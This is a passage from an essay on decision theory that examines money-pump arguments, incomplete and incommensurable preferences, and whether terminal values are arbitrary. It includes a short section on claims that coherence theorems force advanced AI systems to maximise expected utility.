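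The Allais choices need a slightly longer pump. Suppose Ruth chooses as many people do, preferring the certain million (A) to B, and the 10% chance of $5 million (D) to C. The trader will toss a coin and give her C on heads and B on tails. After heads she would pay, say, $10 to swap C for D, and after tails she would pay $10 to swap B for A. Her overall chances are:

| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
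|---|---|---|---|
| C on heads, B on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| D on heads, A on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |

She would be paying $10 for the odds she already had. She foresees this, so before the toss she accepts the trader's offer to cancel the swaps for $5. She could have had the same coin toss for free by refusing every offer.

Keeping to a plan is a more attractive reply here than it was with the train tickets. If Ruth's preferences are otherwise transitive, she can rank all the plans before the toss, pick the best and follow it. Gustafsson would object that once the coin has landed tails, it no longer matters what she would have received on heads. But someone who defends the Allais choices has already rejected a very similar rule, that the part two gambles share should make no difference to which one is preferred. The pump relies on a premise close to the disputed axiom, so it is unlikely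 to persuade anyone who has thought about the axiom and rejects it.

For continuity, Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money pump. If Ruth puts friendship absolutely first, she will pay a fixed amount for any chance of having friends, however small. The trader can make the chance so small that he will almost certainly keep the money and give nothing in return. But Ruth does not face a sure loss, and she values the chance more than the money she paid for it. Gustafsson is unsure that the principle against such trades is as plausible as the one against paying for what you could keep for free.

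### Gaps in a person's preferences

Completeness matters more than it appears to, because Gustafsson assumes it when he argues for the full versions of transitivity, independence and continuity. Suppose Ruth has no preference between a piano and a small boat, and would still have none if £50 were added to the piano. Her preferences are incomplete, because if the two were equally good, the extra £50 would make the piano the better option.

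Ruth owns the piano and has £50. She swaps both for the boat, then swaps the boat for the piano alone. Neither trade went against her preferences, yet she has lost £50. But she could just as well have refused one of the trades, and the trader might then have gained nothing.

Gustafsson agrees that this pump doesn't force her to lose. He builds a longer one with the help of a rule of caution: don't pass up an option if continuing might leave you with something worse and cannot leave you with anything better. Ruth now has only the piano to trade, and accepting an offer again ends the dealing:

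1. Pay £10 and keep the piano.
2. Pay £20 and keep the piano.
3. Swap the piano for the boat.
4. Swap the piano for the boat and pay £10.

At the fourth offer she has no preference, so she might accept. At the third, she should take the boat if she is cautious, since refusing it could lead to paying £10 for the same boat and cannot lead to anything she prefers. The second offer is then a choice between taking the boat and paying £20 to keep the piano, and since she has no preference there either, she might pay. At the first offer, if she is cautious, she should therefore pay £10 to keep a piano she already owns rather than risk paying £20.

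People can avoid all this by never taking an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. If Ruth has refused to pay £10 for the piano, she won't pay £20 for it, and if she has turned down the boat when it was free, she won't pay £10 for it. She can then refuse the first offer knowing that she will keep all her money and end up with either the piano or the boat.

The rule also never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she looks ahead. Say she turned down the piano with £50 and must now choose between two other things. Because she looked ahead, at least one of them is not worse than the piano with £50. If the other is worse, the rule excludes it. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred the excluded option to the remaining one. But then, by transitivity, the remaining option would also be worse than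 the piano with £50, which contradicts what she knew when she turned it down.

Gustafsson considers a closely related rule, that a person should keep to a plan unless she prefers to depart from it. He grants that his pump would fail if rationality required this, but he doubts that it does. When the fourth offer arrives, the free boat is no longer available, and Ruth has no preference between the piano and the boat at a cost of £10. Having turned down a better deal earlier does not seem enough to make choosing the boat irrational at that point.

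But Ruth can rely on the rule even if it isn't a requirement, as long as she is permitted to follow it and knows that she will. Gustafsson maintains that she should be cautious even if she is certain what she will do later. This seems to be the weakest step in his case for completeness, because she would be paying £10 to guard against a choice she knows she won't make.

The rule has drawbacks. Ruth has to remember what she has turned down, and her choice between the same two things can depend on her past. She must also know the offers in advance. If she gives up the piano and £50 for the boat and the boat unexpectedly sinks, someone might then offer her the piano alone. The piano alone is worse than what she turned down, but so is having nothing. The rule excludes both, so in such cases she would have to set the rule aside.

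### Whether theorems settle the matter

Some writers on AI safety go further than Gustafsson. They claim mathematical theorems show that any agent without a utility function will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They add that advanced AI systems would avoid such strategies and would therefore behave as if they maximised expected utility.

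A critic argued that none of the theorems these writers cited shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses suffered by people who break the axioms, and neither is Savage's, which derives a person's probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they concern bets accepted by people whose degrees of belief violate the rules of probability, and they place no restriction on preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

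Money-pump arguments connect broken axioms with losses, but they depend on premises that someone can reasonably reject, such as the premise that an agent should ignore past options. The critic also noted that Gustafsson argues about what rationality requires, whereas the claim about AI is a prediction. A capable system with gaps in its preferences could avoid losses by following the rule about rejected options, whether or not rationality required it.

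One commenter replied that all theorems have assumptions, and that nobody lists all of them when summarising a theorem in English. The commenter also proved a small theorem of the kind the critic had said didn't exist. If an agent has a price for every switch between two situations, and no series of switches that returns it to its starting point makes it pay overall, then it cannot be willing to pay for each switch in a circle. The critic accepted the proof but pointed out that it excludes only circles and doesn't establish a utility function. An agent with a price for every switch also has no gaps in its preferences to begin with.

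By the end, the two agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made an error or just left out some detail. The omission seems more serious than a missing detail, because an argument that assumes completeness cannot show that an agent with incomplete preferences must acquire a utility function.

### Maurice and the description of outcomes

Ruth could also escape the first pump by saying that she prefers an ordinary weekend in Leeds to one in Hull, but prefers Hull if going to Leeds means paying for a ticket she already had. She would then refuse to pay the £5, and her preferences, properly described, might not be circular.

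John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) is about how far this kind of redescription can go. A Humean, in Broome's sense, believes that no preference is irrational in itself, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as circular ones. Many people who accept the axioms hold roughly this view, since it lets them demand consistency without telling anyone what to want.

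Broome's example is Maurice, whose choices Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out in detail. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would look cowardly. He seems to choose in a circle. He replies that there are two ways of staying at home, and that he ranks his options like this:

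home when the alternative was Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home when the alternative was mountaineering

This ranking is transitive, and Maurice sounds quite reasonable. But anyone can redescribe their options in the same way, as Ruth could with Leeds, Hull and York, and then transitivity rules out nothing a person could actually do.

Broome argues that avoiding this requires some limit on which differences can justify a preference. His rule for when outcomes count as different would set such a limit. So would a rule that lets Maurice's two ways of staying at home count as different but requires him to be indifferent between them. Under either rule, rationality would sometimes rule out an individual preference, which a Humean cannot accept. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either stop being Humeans or allow any pattern of choices.

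James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate position by asking whether Maurice would choose the kind of staying at home that has Rome as its alternative over mountaineering. If he would, he really does care what the alternative to staying at home is, and his choices make sense. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices for a different reason. Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She loves skiing and would choose the mountains over home under any description of home, so she fails Dreier's test but seems no less reasonable than Maurice.

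Mamou's own defence is that decision theory begins only after someone has fully described the options. Maurice may say that cowardice matters or that it doesn't, but not both, and once he has decided, transitivity applies to the description he chose. This keeps the axioms from being empty, but Broome's problem now arises earlier, when the options are being described. Mamou accepts that a separate theory would have to determine which descriptions are adequate, and leaves open whether that theory could be Humean.

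Gustafsson's answer is less neutral. He thinks Maurice may care about being a coward but not merely about another option having been available. The trader can therefore offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward. If Maurice still prefers mountaineering, his preferences really are circular and the pump works. Gustafsson also holds that it is irrational to care for its own sake about having been money-pumped, which rules out Ruth's way of avoiding the pump. He admits that such restrictions go beyond a purely formal theory of choice. The money pump therefore depends on a judgement about what people may reasonably care about.

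This judgement can determine whether preferences satisfy the axioms. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) studies people who care about what would have happened if they had chosen differently, such as doctors who think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to fail to save one. These preferences can break the axioms if outcomes include only what actually happens, but the paper proves that they satisfy the axioms if each outcome also includes what would have happened otherwise.

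They then apply this to a Russian roulette puzzle in which one gun gives a 5/6 chance of survival and the other 6/7. Suppose someone gives 1 point for choosing the first gun when they would have survived only with that gun, half a point for choosing the second when they would have survived only with the second, and nothing otherwise. If the guns fire independently, the first has an expected score of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, and the second 1/2 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42. This person prefers the more dangerous gun, which seems absurd.

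Koch and colleagues replace the guns with a judge's decision about an arrested person. Release gives a 5/6 chance of no new arrest before trial, and cash bail gives 6/7. On the same assumptions, bail prevents a new arrest in about 14% of cases and causes one in about 12%. A judge who thinks causing an arrest is twice as bad as failing to prevent one would choose release. Many people would find that reasonable, although the numbers are the same as in the gun case and both sets of preferences satisfy the axioms. The two cases differ in whether it makes sense to distinguish causing a bad outcome from failing to prevent one, which the axioms don't determine.

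### How much pressure remains

Once we have settled which differences may matter, the case against circular preferences is strong. It doesn't depend on completeness, and it also covers circles in which a person is indifferent between some neighbouring options. The money pumps against the Allais choices and the common ratio effect don't depend on completeness either, but they are only as convincing as the claim that possibilities that didn't come about should not influence later choices. That may partly explain why participants in the Ohio experiment were more willing to correct violations of transitivity than of independence.

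Ruth has much less reason to fill the gaps in her preferences. She can leave the piano and the boat unranked without losing anything, as long as she remembers what she has turned down and knows which offers are coming. But if her preferences are incomplete, she has no utility function, and Gustafsson's arguments for the full versions of the other axioms no longer apply to her.

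## Values that cannot be ranked against each other

A theory of what Ruth values would lose little if it had a gap between a piano and a boat. But suppose that at twenty she had to choose between a career in law and one in music, and after months of thought she preferred neither. Many philosophers believe such gaps are common among the things people care about most. If they are right, completeness fails in the cases where a utility function would be most useful.

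Two careers are incomparable for Ruth if she prefers neither and they are not equally good. Other conditions look similar from outside. If she is indifferent, the careers are equally good. If she is ignorant, the careers have a ranking but she doesn't know it, perhaps because she can't tell how well she will play at forty. If she is undecided, she hasn't settled what to do, which can happen even if she has a clear ranking but dreads telling her parents. She could also decide without having a preference, by flipping a coin.

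### A slightly better-paid lawyer

The usual way to show that a case isn't indifference is to improve one option a little, as with the £50 added to the piano. Joseph Raz used the example of a lawyer and a clarinettist in 1986, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the idea to the 1950s. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls it the small-improvement argument. In Ruth's case it has three premises:

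1. The law career is neither better nor worse than the music career.
2. The law career with an extra £1,000 a year is better than the law career without it.
3. The better-paid law career is not better than the music career.

If law and music were equally good, the better-paid law career would be better than music, which contradicts premise 3. So law and music are not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better.

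Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, asked 99 people to compare successful careers as a lawyer and an artist. Of these, 42 said that neither was better, and 33 of the 42 said the same after the law career gained two extra holidays. Of those 33, 20 also agreed that law with the holidays was better than law without them, so about a fifth of the whole group made all three judgments. In a comparison between two law firms, only one person out of 97 did.

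Messerli and Reuter describe the 20 participants as violating transitivity. Their answers do so only if "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", rather than that the person has no ranking. The questionnaire offered no way to say "I don't know", so some of the 20 may not have known which option was better or may still have been deciding. A follow-up, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (2017), found that most people gave the full pattern of answers only when the choice was important.

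Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about two particular careers. She starts with a law career so badly paid that it is worse than a music career, and raises the salary a dollar at a time until law is better. It seems odd that a single dollar could take law from worse than music to better. If it can't, then at some salary in between, law is neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary either, because fifty cents more would then make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would take law from worse to better after all.

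This argument resembles the one that nobody is bald because losing one hair never makes a person bald, but Chang denies that it is the same trick. Someone who believes that Ruth has a utility function has to reject the intuition the argument starts from and say that a career in law becomes better than one in music at some exact salary, even if she could never identify that salary.

### What the pattern might mean

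Raz accepts the premises that neither law nor music is better and that the two are not equal, so he concludes that reason permits Ruth to choose either. He calls such options incommensurable, and he thinks some goods depend on people's refusal to compare them. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who gave up companionship for money would be acting against reason. He thinks that refusing to weigh the two is part of being capable of companionship. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The objection matters less for a utility function, which has to fit Ruth's preferences wherever they came from.

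Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but she thinks they can still be compared. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a very bad sculptor, Talentlessi, who is plainly less creative than Mozart, and a line of sculptors running from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each differing slightly from the next in one respect. Chang thinks such a small difference can't make a comparison impossible where it was possible before. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, so he must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. She says the two artists are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

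A sceptic can reply that many small steps add up to a large one. But the outcome of this dispute makes little difference to whether Ruth has a utility function. One number can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another, so a single function cannot represent a fourth relation.

John Broome's explanation is that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. On his view, there is a range of salaries at which it is neither true nor false that law is better than music. He uses what he calls the collapsing principle to argue that this leaves no room for true incomparability. In Ruth's case, the principle implies that if it is false that music is better than law, and not false that law is better than music, then law is better.

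Suppose neither career is better across some range of salaries, and the top of that range is vague. At the borderline salaries, it is false that music is better, and neither true nor false that law is better. The collapsing principle then implies that law is better at those salaries, so they aren't borderline after all and the range must have a sharp edge. Broome finds a perfectly sharp edge implausible and concludes that the range doesn't exist.

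Critics have found many counterexamples to the principle, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability. Broome's explanation could still be right even if this argument for it fails. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the three premises can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. When Ruth says that the better-paid law career isn't better than music, she may mean only that it isn't clearly better.

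Perhaps there is an answer and Ruth hasn't found it. Chang replies with the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. Someone who has tasted both might judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what fact about her own taste she could be missing. But careers can't be sampled as easily as drinks, so ignorance could still explain Ruth's case.

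Or perhaps she has no preference yet and will form one through experience. *A Procedural Model of Decreasing Indecisiveness* (Abul Naga and Papi, 2025) describes someone who starts out indecisive and gradually discovers what she prefers. At any time she prefers one option only if its score exceeds the other's by more than a threshold. The threshold shrinks as she gets older, and at the end she has an ordinary ranking.

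A threshold of this kind limits how large the gaps in Ruth's preferences can be. Suppose she gets two pay rises in law, each big enough for her to prefer the higher salary. Together they are worth more than twice the threshold, so music cannot lie within the threshold of both the lowest-paid and the highest-paid law career. If she has no preference between music and either of those law careers, a single score with a threshold doesn't describe her.

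### Several functions in place of one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern already thought it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither choose between two options nor call them equally desirable. In 1962 Robert Aumann examined what remains of their theorem without completeness, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok developed the result in 2004. In place of one utility function, the person has a set of them. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, calls this the multi-utility framework. Its rule is:

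A ≿ B exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for A as for B, for every function u in the set.

Suppose Ruth's set contains two utility functions. Each weighs everything she cares about, but one gives more weight to income and the other to playing music.

| Career | Income-heavy function | Music-heavy function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 3 |
| Better-paid law | 11 | 4 |
| Music | 4 | 9 |

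Ruth prefers better-paid law to law because it scores higher on both functions, the one that gives more weight to income and the one that gives more weight to music. She has no preference between law and music because law scores higher on the first function and music scores higher on the second. The same is true of better-paid law and music. These are the three premises of the small-improvement argument, and no single utility function could reproduce them.

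A large enough change in pay would give Ruth a preference. Suppose each extra £1,000 adds a point on both functions. If law paid £6,000 more, it would score 16 and 9, beating music on one function and tying on the other, so she would prefer law. If law paid £6,000 less, it would score 4 and −3, and she would prefer music. Between those two salaries, a range of £12,000, she has no preference.

The functions can also rank gambles whose outcomes Ruth can't rank. The philosopher Caspar Hare devised a puzzle about this in 2010. Suppose a coin will decide Ruth's career, and she can choose between two arrangements, one of which adds £1,000 a year however the coin lands. The functions give music with the extra money scores of 5 and 10.

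| Arrangement | Heads | Tails | Income-heavy average | Music-heavy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the money | Better-paid law | Better-paid music | 8 | 7 |
| Without it | Music | Law | 7 | 6 |

Suppose a woman must choose between two arrangements in which a coin toss decides her career. Under the first, heads gives her law and tails gives her music. The second reverses these outcomes and pays less for each career. Hare thinks she should choose the first, and both of her utility functions favour it, because each arrangement gives her an even chance of law and of music, and the first pays more for either. Yet however the coin lands, she won't prefer the career she gets to the one she would have had under the second arrangement. The argument for the first arrangement depends on the independence axiom, which the multi-utility framework keeps.

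Ruth can't choose a career from the two functions alone, but she could get an answer by taking a weighted average of them. If the income-heavy function gets a weight of w and the music-heavy one gets 1 − w, law scores 3 + 7w and music scores 9 − 5w, so law scores higher whenever w is more than a half. Every such average is an ordinary utility function that is consistent with all the preferences she already has.

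The result of using equal weights depends on how each function is scaled. Here, equal weights make law and music exactly equal. If the music-heavy function is multiplied by ten, which changes none of the preferences it represents, law gets 20 and music gets 47. Nothing in Ruth's preferences makes one scale more correct than the other.

### Letting people decline to rank

Most experiments on the axioms forced people to choose, so they could not have directly detected a gap in people's preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, recruited 639 Americans online and gave each 50 comparisons between gambles. The prizes depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb. For example, one gamble paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was, and another paid $9 or $11. People could rank either gamble above the other, rank them equally,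 or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

Rewarding people for an honest "I don't know" is hard because someone else then has to choose for them. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would estimate their preferences from their answers, then choose between two other gambles for them. The algorithm would ignore every "I don't know", so participants had some reason not to invent a preference.

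When asked to compare gambles, 39% of participants said "I don't know" at least once. The answer came up in about 3% of all comparisons, and those who used it did so 3.3 times in 50 on average. Participants also seemed to distinguish it from indifference. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People tended to say "I don't know" when the gambles were very different and "the same" when they were more alike.

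Uncertainty about the word of the day explains little of this. When Nielsen and Rigotti ran the experiment with known odds, 37% of people still said at least once that they didn't know. This suggests that their tastes about risk were unsettled.

Two higher figures from the same work are less informative. In one version, 76% of people said at least once that they didn't know, but they had good reason to be unsure because the experimenters had hidden some prizes and written others as algebra. In the main group, 95% at least once stated a preference and then chose the opposite when forced to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps people weren't aware of, which would raise the share with incomplete preferences to 98%, but slips and changes of mind would also produce reversals.

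Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that honest answers may not pay best under the algorithm. In their own experiment, which has stricter incentives, people bet on which of two shapes was larger. Many choices didn't fit even very flexible models of complete preferences. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half the subjects chose as people with incomplete preferences would. But both experiments concern uncertainty about the world. Everyone who bets on shapes wants to pick the larger one, so their difficulty isn't evidence about conflicts between values.

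*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports an experiment with real goods. People could pay a small sum to put off choosing between headsets, and 35% did so at least once. For most of these people, transitive preferences that left some headsets unranked against each other described their choices better than a complete ranking did.

The closest thing to Ruth's choice between lives is a survey of 2,050 adults in the Netherlands, reported in Burone and Decancq's *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (2026). Each person compared their own life with one that had perfect health and social relations but less income, starting at half of theirs. The income then moved up or down depending on their answer, for up to ten rounds. At some point 26% answered "Don't know", which ended the questions. These people took longer over the comparison. "Don't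 know" was more common among people in poorer health, for whom the alternative meant a bigger change in health. It was also more common among people who found the questions unclear, so confusion probably accounts for part of the 26%. Burone and Decancq don't say whether the rest had incommensurable values or hadn't finished forming their preferences.

Suppose a man prefers his own life to a perfectly healthy one on €600 a month, prefers the healthy life at €1,200, and can't rank the two at incomes in between. An official who wants a single figure for his well-being might use €600, €1,200 or some weighted average. The choice greatly affects who counts as worst off, since fewer than half the people in the worst-off tenth by the lower figure were still there by the upper one. Burone and Decancq argue that people's preferences don't determine the right weight, so whoever sets it is making a moral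 judgement.

### Plural values and correct weights

Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values are distinct and often conflict, with no common measure to settle the conflict. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that if Berlin is right, no single ranking covers all outcomes, so no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. This is part of a larger argument against giving AI systems fixed goals.

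The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that having many values doesn't by itself entail that they are incommensurable. Ruth valued both friends and years of life, and a single function ranked all four lives in her table. It is also not clear that incommensurability requires more than one value, since someone who valued only pleasure might still be unable to rank a long, mild pleasure against a short, exquisite one.

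Spizzirri's argument therefore depends on a further premise, that "there are no correct weights" for combining the values. Taken strictly, this means that no set of weights is better than any other, which is hard to believe. A city that saves a thousand lives by closing one street to cars trades a little liberty for a great deal of safety. Weights that ranked keeping the street open higher would be mistaken, and few people would say the two options can't be ranked.

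A more plausible version is that many weights are reasonable and none is uniquely correct. This allows gaps in the ranking but doesn't guarantee one in every conflict. If the reasonable weights on Ruth's income-heavy function ranged from a third to two thirds, neither career would be better. If they were all above a half, law would be better, even though no weight would be uniquely correct. Read this way, Berlin's view supports a set of utility functions and rules out the claim that one of them is the right one.

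Spizzirri replies that a set only postpones the problem. Anyone who has to act must choose one option, so they must weigh the values after all, pick arbitrarily or ask someone else. But an arbitrary pick need not go against anything Ruth values. If she tosses a coin and becomes a musician, she hasn't given music a higher weight or taken an option she thinks is worse. If more offers may follow, she should remember what she has turned down, as with the piano and the boat.

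Ruth might weigh income against music the same way every time and have complete preferences, even if nothing makes her weights better than her sister's. She would then have a utility function in the theorem's full sense. Berlin's premise would show only that she could reasonably have had a different function, not that this one misrepresents her.

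## Whether terminal values are arbitrary

Ruth and her sister could reasonably weigh income against music differently, so Ruth's weights are arbitrary in one mild sense. People who call a value arbitrary usually mean something harsher. They may mean that nobody can give a reason for it, that it is an accident of evolution, that it distinguishes between things that don't really differ, or that an irrelevant cue would have changed it. Any of these might leave Ruth without a utility function, or with one but unsure why she should follow it.

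### When the reasons run out

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he exercises to stay healthy, and that he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. Hume thinks the man could not say why he hates pain.

Ruth would reach the same point with friendship. A chain of reasons can only go on forever, return to an earlier reason, or stop. Nobody has endless reasons, and going in a circle wouldn't help. If she wanted friends only to make her happy, and happiness only to attract friends, she would have no reason to want either. So if she values anything, some of her reasons must stop, and they stop at her terminal values. A terminal value is partly defined by having no further reason behind it, so this can hardly be a defect. It doesn't affect the utility function either, which in Yudkowsky's penicillin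 example assigns 1 to the sister's survival without including a reason for it.

Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that desires, unlike beliefs, don't represent the world and so can't be false. He concluded that reason can fault a desire only if it rests on a false belief, or if someone chooses means that won't achieve what they want. So he thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. He could still condemn someone for this preference, because he believed that we judge people's characters by feeling and not by reason alone. Someone with this preference could also be coherent. For example, they could assign a utility of 1 to an unscratched finger in a destroyed world and 0 to a scratched finger in an intact one, and choose between gambles by their expected utility.

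The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) argued in an interview with the journal *Cogito* that there are reasons for caring about things. He said that anyone who can't believe in such reasons should also stop believing in reasons for belief, and then we might as well "give up both philosophy and science". The interviewer objected that the strange part was the idea of reasons that don't depend on what people happen to care about. The objection seems fair, because someone could accept that evidence gives everyone a reason to believe something and still doubt that anything gives everyone a reason to care.

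Parfit and Hume can agree that the person who would sacrifice the world has a utility function, but they disagree about how much authority it has. On Parfit's view, the person is making a mistake by following it, while on Hume's, only the person's other desires could count against it.

### Values with an evolutionary history

A value with no reason behind it still has a cause. Parents who cared about their children presumably left more descendants than parents who didn't, which helps explain why it seems obvious that people should look after their children. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that such explanations are a problem for realists, who believe that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes.

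Street asks realists how natural selection is related to these independent truths. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have pushed our values in the right direction. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. Realists could instead say that our ancestors survived partly because they could grasp what was really good. But a simpler explanation is that selection favored caring about children because it made people feed and protect them, which it would have done whether or not children mattered independently of anyone's attitudes. Street concludes that realism fails and that what is valuable depends on our attitudes.

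Realists have several replies. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. David Enoch suggested in 2010 that realists could explain why our attitudes match the moral facts without any tracking. Selection gave us attitudes that favour survival, so if survival is generally good, our attitudes fit the truth reasonably well even though neither produced the other. But this reply assumes that survival is good, and selection would have led us to believe that whether or not it was true. A realist could answer that we have to use moral judgement to assess moral judgement, just as we have to use our eyesight to test it.

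Pain is probably the realists' best example, since it is hard to believe that evolution has misled us about whether agony is bad. Street responds that pain involves disliking a sensation, which is itself an attitude, so realists who appeal to pain have given up their position. But realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel can accept that pain's badness depends on how it feels to the sufferer and still deny that it depends on what anyone believes about value.

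Ruth's preferences can be represented by a utility function whichever side is right, because the axioms concern how her preferences fit together, not where they came from. Evolution's influence on her values undermines the function's authority only if realism is true. If Ruth's friendships matter because she and her friends care about them, there is no independent truth that evolution could have led her away from. Street presents this as an advantage of antirealism, because it lets people accept that their values have causes unrelated to reason without concluding that the values are mistaken.

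Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) describes how evolution gave humans many separate values. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but early humans had no concept of a gene and couldn't pursue that goal directly. Instead, they evolved desires for things such as sweet food, sex and company, which had tended to help spread genes. These desires remained when circumstances changed, and people now use contraception without feeling that they have missed the point of sex. People care about the things they desire, so Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that they should start trying to spread their genes.

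If this is right, human values probably can't be written as a short formula. We also have some reason to expect them to be inconsistent, because desires that developed separately needn't trade off against each other at a steady rate. But someone would still have to look at Ruth's preferences to find out whether they violate the axioms.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man whose preferences seem arbitrary. The man cares about how he will feel on every future day except Tuesdays. He would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, even though he minds pain as much as anyone once a Tuesday arrives. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays or that he will be a different person then. Parfit argues that the man is irrational because the fact that a pain will happen on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it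 to a milder one.

The man's preferences can nevertheless satisfy all four axioms, and they do if he ranks all prospects by expected utility. Suppose that on Monday he gives each outcome a utility equal to minus the units of pain it contains on days other than Tuesday. An operation that causes 90 units of pain on Tuesday scores 0, and one that causes 10 units on Wednesday scores −10. He would prefer a coin toss between the Tuesday operation and 18 units of pain on Wednesday to the Wednesday operation, because the toss has an expected utility of −9.

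This works only if an outcome can include the day of the week. The man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, and mild pain on Wednesday to agony on Wednesday. If agony were the same outcome on both days, it would rank both above and below mild pain on Wednesday. If Parfit is right that the day gives no reason for a preference, the two agonies count as one outcome under John Broome's rule, and the man has no utility function. So a pointless distinction can prevent a utility function, but only if we first judge the distinction irrational and use that judgement to decide which outcomes are the same.

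The man also changes his mind at midnight. On Monday he would pay £10 to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, even if it would hurt more. On Tuesday morning he would pay much more to move it back. His preferences may be coherent on each day, but they don't share a utility function.

Street defended a version of this man in a later paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. The philosopher Richard Chappell sets out the defence and replies to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street considers a character called Indy, whose attitude to Tuesday pain stays the same on Tuesdays, and sets aside the man whose attitude changes at midnight. That man's earlier self arranges for him to suffer on Tuesday, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plan. Indy feels the pain but remains calm and detached from it, rather like a Buddhist monk enduring hot coals.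 He doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, so his indifference beforehand seems much less irrational.

Chappell objects that Indy's preferences may have nothing to do with Tuesdays as such. If Indy were in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. Chappell therefore imagines giving Indy a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and a machine that makes him fully experience intense suffering on Tuesday, without his usual detachment. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

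The machine removes the most sympathetic explanation of the preference. But Chappell's verdict on the preference that remains rests on intuition, and a follower of Hume could say that the man is merely strange. Persuading a Humean would require explaining why a line at Tuesday is worse than other lines people draw. One suggestion is that values, like scientific theories, should be simple and free of special exceptions, but that would count against most of what people care about. Ruth, for example, cares more about her friends than about equally kind strangers, and someone who wanted only toothache would have simpler values than hers.

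Parfit used the example in a wider discussion of attitudes to time, where the same difficulty arises. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) observes that common sense approves of some ways of caring about when things happen and rejects others, but that these judgements are surprisingly hard to justify. For example, many people would rather have a good experience sooner than later, and we find this less baffling than indifference to future Tuesdays.

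### Prices from social security numbers

A value might seem natural to the person who has it and still depend on something irrelevant. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested this with 55 business students and six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Any of these answers might lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

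The table shows how much the students with the lowest and highest numbers said they would pay, on average:

| Product | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

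Students with the highest numbers offered more than twice as much for everything. Yet more than 95% of all students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. They seemed to know which of two similar things they preferred without knowing how much either was worth to them.

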